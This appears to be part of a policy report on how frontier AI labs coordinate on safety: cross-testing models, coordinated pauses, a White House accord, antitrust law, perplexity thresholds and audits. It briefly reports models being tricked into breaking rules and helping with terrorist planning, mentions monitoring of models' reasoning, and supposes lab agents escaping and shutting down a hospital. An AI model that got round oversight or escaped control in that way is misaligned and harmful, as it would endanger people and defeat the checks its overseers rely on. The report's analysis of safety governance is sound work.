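Two members, Anthropic and OpenAI, have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic ran its own alignment tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI ran its tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

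Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with requests such as planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI found that Claude was good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but easier than o3 to trick into breaking its rules. On some factual questions, Claude declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

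Such an exchange can reveal faults that a lab has stopped noticing in its own models. But each company designed its tests with its own models in mind, so the results don't give a fair ranking. The models were also already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the companies published their findings in August. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests the companies may have avoided unreleased models because they feared regulators. Testing a rival's model before its release would do more good, because the rival could still hold it back.

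Labs also cooperate against common opponents. In April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese groups from copying their models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). That month the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said his staff monitored such cooperation. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets a group of organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports critics' argument that even this may break competition law, because members get a powerful model that nobody else can use.

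None of this requires a lab to give up a product or a month of development. A lab loses very little by sharing a warning about hackers.

### Proposals for slowing down together

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Labs test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
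3. The other labs learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The labs study the dangerous capability and prepare safeguards.
5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme would give labs less reason to hide bad news. Suppose a model fails a hacking test, and the safeguards take two months to build. If its developer pauses alone and loses $500 million a month in business, reporting the failure costs it $1 billion. If every lab pauses, customers have no better model to switch to, and the loss might be only $100 million.

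The scheme would also tempt a lab that is far behind to raise a false alarm to hold back the leader, since that lab loses little in a joint pause. And when labs are notified that one lab's model has a certain ability, they learn that the ability is within reach. Alaga and Schuett considered several ways to run the scheme. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor to test all their models, or wait for a law that forces them to pause.

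In July 2026, employees inside the companies backed the idea of slowing together by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition about competitive pressure described in the first section. They could not commit their employers to anything, but Amodei adopted the petition's phrase for his September essay and linked to the petition.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each lab would let in embedded evaluators, which he calls the key to verifying any promise about pace. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where there are legal obstacles. According to Holland & Knight, this agreement could limit the computing power labs use, the kinds of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement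 with authoritarian ones.

The White House accord of 29 September required much less. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the one-page text at length. It begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each signatory promised to monitor its models, have an internal team and then an outsider check the monitoring, and put a board committee in charge of fixing any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, but did not promise to slow down.

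Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This slightly understates the promise of outside checks but describes the accord's position on pace well.

In November 2026, OpenAI again proposed limits. In the appeal that Altman and Brockman signed, it called for labs to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, a lab would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. OpenAI also wants to limit how much more intelligent AI can become than people, though the limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit, Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details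 would matter a lot.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested a similar idea, an agreed limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year. By 2026, OpenAI had suggested a way to measure the improvement but had not given a figure for the limit.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Any lab is free to slow down by itself, but if it agrees with its competitors to do so, it may break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some such agreements, including price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

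Courts usually treat an agreement among competitors purely to produce less as a form of price fixing. Holland & Knight warn that if a court puts a slowdown in that category, a safety argument is unlikely to save it. They cite a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers barred its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem, since Congress had already decided in favour of it.

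The engineers' case looks bad for the labs because they too argue that competition makes their products dangerous. But some lawyers think a slowdown could survive an antitrust challenge. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also thinks the law protects restrictions that are necessary to a useful joint project. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge told the labs, in effect, that they had described their plan badly, and that if they had agreed on safety tests, any delay would have been a side effect.

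Describing the agreement differently would help only if the new description were true. A lab that agrees to run a test and releases its model as soon as it passes has accepted a safety standard, but if the lab agrees to wait until July whatever the test shows, it has accepted a limit on output.

An agreement about safety can reduce safety if it limits how much each lab does. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to make them cleaner than the law required. Labs could make the same mistake by agreeing that nobody will test for longer than six weeks, so a common standard should be a minimum that any lab can exceed.

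Existing laws protect some cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and they can limit damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. But Felstead points out that the act does not cover agreements to restrict output. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats. It might protect a lab that warns others about a hacking method, though probably not one that reveals when it will release its next model.

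Felstead suggests amending the research act to allow pauses that respond to a particular danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. Congress could also pass an exemption for sharing information about AI risks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act faster by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. They were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Labs can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan.

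Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called this "moat-digging" and suspects that the companies want regulation and an exemption to keep competitors out. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet with any frontier lab that has a concern.

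Kanter's answer is convincing for incident reports and joint tests, so competition law is a poor excuse for labs that neglect them. His answer doesn't settle how the law would treat a joint pause. Officials' support wouldn't settle that either, because customers can also sue, as four subscribers did in September. A court might consider official guidance but would not have to follow it. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

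A law that slowed every lab would avoid most of this difficulty, because the labs would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. That is one advantage of the federal rules Amodei proposed in November over the voluntary coordination he proposed in September.

### Finding a common measure

Labs that agree to stop at a threshold need to know when they have reached it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes using perplexity for this purpose. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

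A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives the probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually follow, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives the right token a probability of one half the first time and one quarter the second, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. A perfect predictor would score 0, so lower is better.

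This table gives the published scores on OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own code. The last column converts each score into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right tokens, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
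| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki argues that surprising abilities tend to emerge as this number falls. He wants labs to agree on a limit nobody will cross until researchers reach a particular goal, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He also wants shared rules for testing models in the next range to be in place by the time anyone first uses them.

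A limit on perplexity would stay equally strict as engineers learned to train models more efficiently, whereas a limit on computing power would become looser. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure for many possible agreements on pace. But Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Labs would therefore have to choose a limit without knowing whether a dangerous ability would appear just before or just after models reached it.

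Scores from different labs are also hard to compare, partly because each lab divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to 80 for each. If one lab's system splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 125, the models score 0.80 and 0.64. The second model seems to have passed OpenAI's next range, although it predicts the passage no better than the first.

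Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing by the length of the passage in bytes, the units in which computers store text. That would solve the problem, but labs would still have to choose the text. A model trained mostly on computer code will look better on OpenAI's test than one trained mostly on novels. Labs need to use the same text, but if they publish it, a lab can train on it and get an inflated score. An outside body could keep the text secret and run the test for everyone.

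Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. It measures pretraining, but labs then teach their models to reason at length and use tools, which can greatly increase their abilities without lowering the score. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though almost three years separate them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made by late 2025.

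Some text is impossible to predict, so nobody knows the best possible score. Suppose the best possible score on a test, which is the lowest, is 0.60. A model that improves from 0.80 to 0.70 has removed half of its avoidable error. A further improvement from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of what remains, though the score falls by only half as much. So near the minimum, a tiny change could be a big advance.

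Pachocki acknowledges all these weaknesses and proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity would be a poor basis for a limit by itself, but labs could use it to identify models that need closer examination. He proposed no figure or date for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Microsoft soon published the score in the table. OpenAI had let Microsoft use the same test, and the two companies divide text the same way, so their scores are comparable. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to publish its scores too, but noted that legal restrictions after its stock market listing might prevent this until 14 December.

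### Checking that labs comply

People outside a company can estimate how much computing power it owns from its chip purchases and the electricity its data centres use. They can't tell how much of that computing power goes to training a new model rather than answering customers' questions. They can test a released model, but the lab may already be using a much better one internally. And a lab's description of its safeguards doesn't prove they are switched on, as OpenAI's unused monitors showed in July.

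An evaluator inside the company could check training records and rerun a perplexity test. Limits on using AI to improve AI would be harder to enforce, because thousands of employees may use AI agents for ordinary programming, and some of that work will speed up the next model. The evaluator would have to distinguish a forbidden research project from a routine bug fix.

How often evaluators check matters as much as what they can see. Suppose a lab gains $300 million a month by secretly breaking a limit and loses $1 billion when someone finds out. It profits if it can cheat for more than about three months and ten days. If evaluators check thoroughly every three months, the lab can gain at most $900 million before they catch it, which is less than it loses. If they check only once a year, it could gain up to $3.6 billion.

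The White House accord would not stop that lab. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, signatories need an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord names no common one and no standard testing method. Each company can therefore choose a different auditor with different tests. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though the FTC can investigate companies under existing law and has begun to do so.

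Alaga and Schuett's idea of a shared auditor would help. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it applied the same checks at both, it could tell each company whether the other had passed, without revealing secret designs or release dates. This would also reduce the legal risk, because competitors would exchange less sensitive information.

### Companies outside the agreement

No agreement so far includes every frontier lab, even within the United States. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign the White House accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. xAI and Nvidia signed the accord but were not on Felstead's list of Forum members.

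Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord too, but he thinks labs will fix their own models without a joint slowdown, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. A slowdown without Meta would leave a well-funded competitor free to hire the other labs' frustrated researchers.

The absence of Chinese labs would be a bigger gap in an agreement among American labs. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If every American lab stopped at a threshold and Chinese labs kept up their pace, a Chinese lab would typically reach it about seven months later. The American labs would then have to resume, bring the Chinese labs into the agreement or let them take the lead. The American labs might have longer if Chinese labs depend on copying American models, since there would be no new ones to copy.

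Developers of open-weight models could join an agreement to delay a release, but they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Any threshold they share with other labs would therefore have to apply before publication.

So far the American and Chinese governments have agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping made the agreement at their summit in September 2026. China gave a similar account of it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and both sides expected another round of talks in November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

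A warning channel could help even governments that distrust each other. If an American lab's agents escaped and shut down a Chinese hospital, China might think the United States had attacked it. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation. The danger is realistic, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

The US-China incident channel will work only if the two governments learn about incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its main AI companies report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents justify a warning. The United States has no federal reporting rule yet.

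Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can currently achieve. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it is unlikely to accept a limit that would keep it in second place. The United States wants to keep its lead. Warnings do not require either country to give up its position in the race.

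### What labs need to know about one another

In its November appeal, OpenAI complained that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and gave its September pause as an example. This uncertainty can determine whether a lab is careful. In the assurance game, being careful was a lab's better choice only if it thought its rival was more than 50 per cent likely to be careful too.

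An audit could change that estimate. Suppose a lab thinks its rival is 40 per cent likely to be careful, and the rival then passes an audit. If careful labs pass 90 per cent of the time and careless ones 30 per cent, the estimate should rise to:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 67 per cent

The lab can now risk being careful. But if the audit is so lenient that careless labs pass 80 per cent of the time, the estimate rises only to 43 per cent, and the lab still races. Labs that choose their own auditors may therefore learn little from one another's audits.

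The proposals differ in how much of this knowledge they would provide.

| Arrangement | What a lab could learn about its rivals | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Some threats and weaknesses | Agreement announced in 2025, with few public details |
| Coordinated pausing | Which models have failed a test, and who has paused | Only a proposal |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether rivals follow their own safety rules, if the evaluators may publish it | At work in Anthropic and OpenAI, on different terms |
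| White House accord | That an outsider has checked a rival's controls | Six companies have signed, with no common test |
| Perplexity scores | How strong a rival's pretrained model is | Published by OpenAI and Microsoft, with no agreed limit |
| US–China incident channel | Serious accidents abroad, if governments pass on the warnings | Agreed by both governments |

OpenAI offered perplexity scores as a step towards shared standards. These scores would show how capable a rival's model is but not whether anyone is monitoring it, so they wouldn't resolve OpenAI's own complaint. Embedded evaluators would come much closer to resolving it, provided they used the same checklist at every lab and could publish the answers.

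Anthropic lets METR check whether it keeps its safety commitments, but OpenAI has not yet given its rivals that kind of information about itself. OpenAI may therefore soon know more about Anthropic's standards than Anthropic knows about OpenAI's. But Anthropic has been careful not to present its call for a slowdown as a promise to investors. In its stock market filing, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic said that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".
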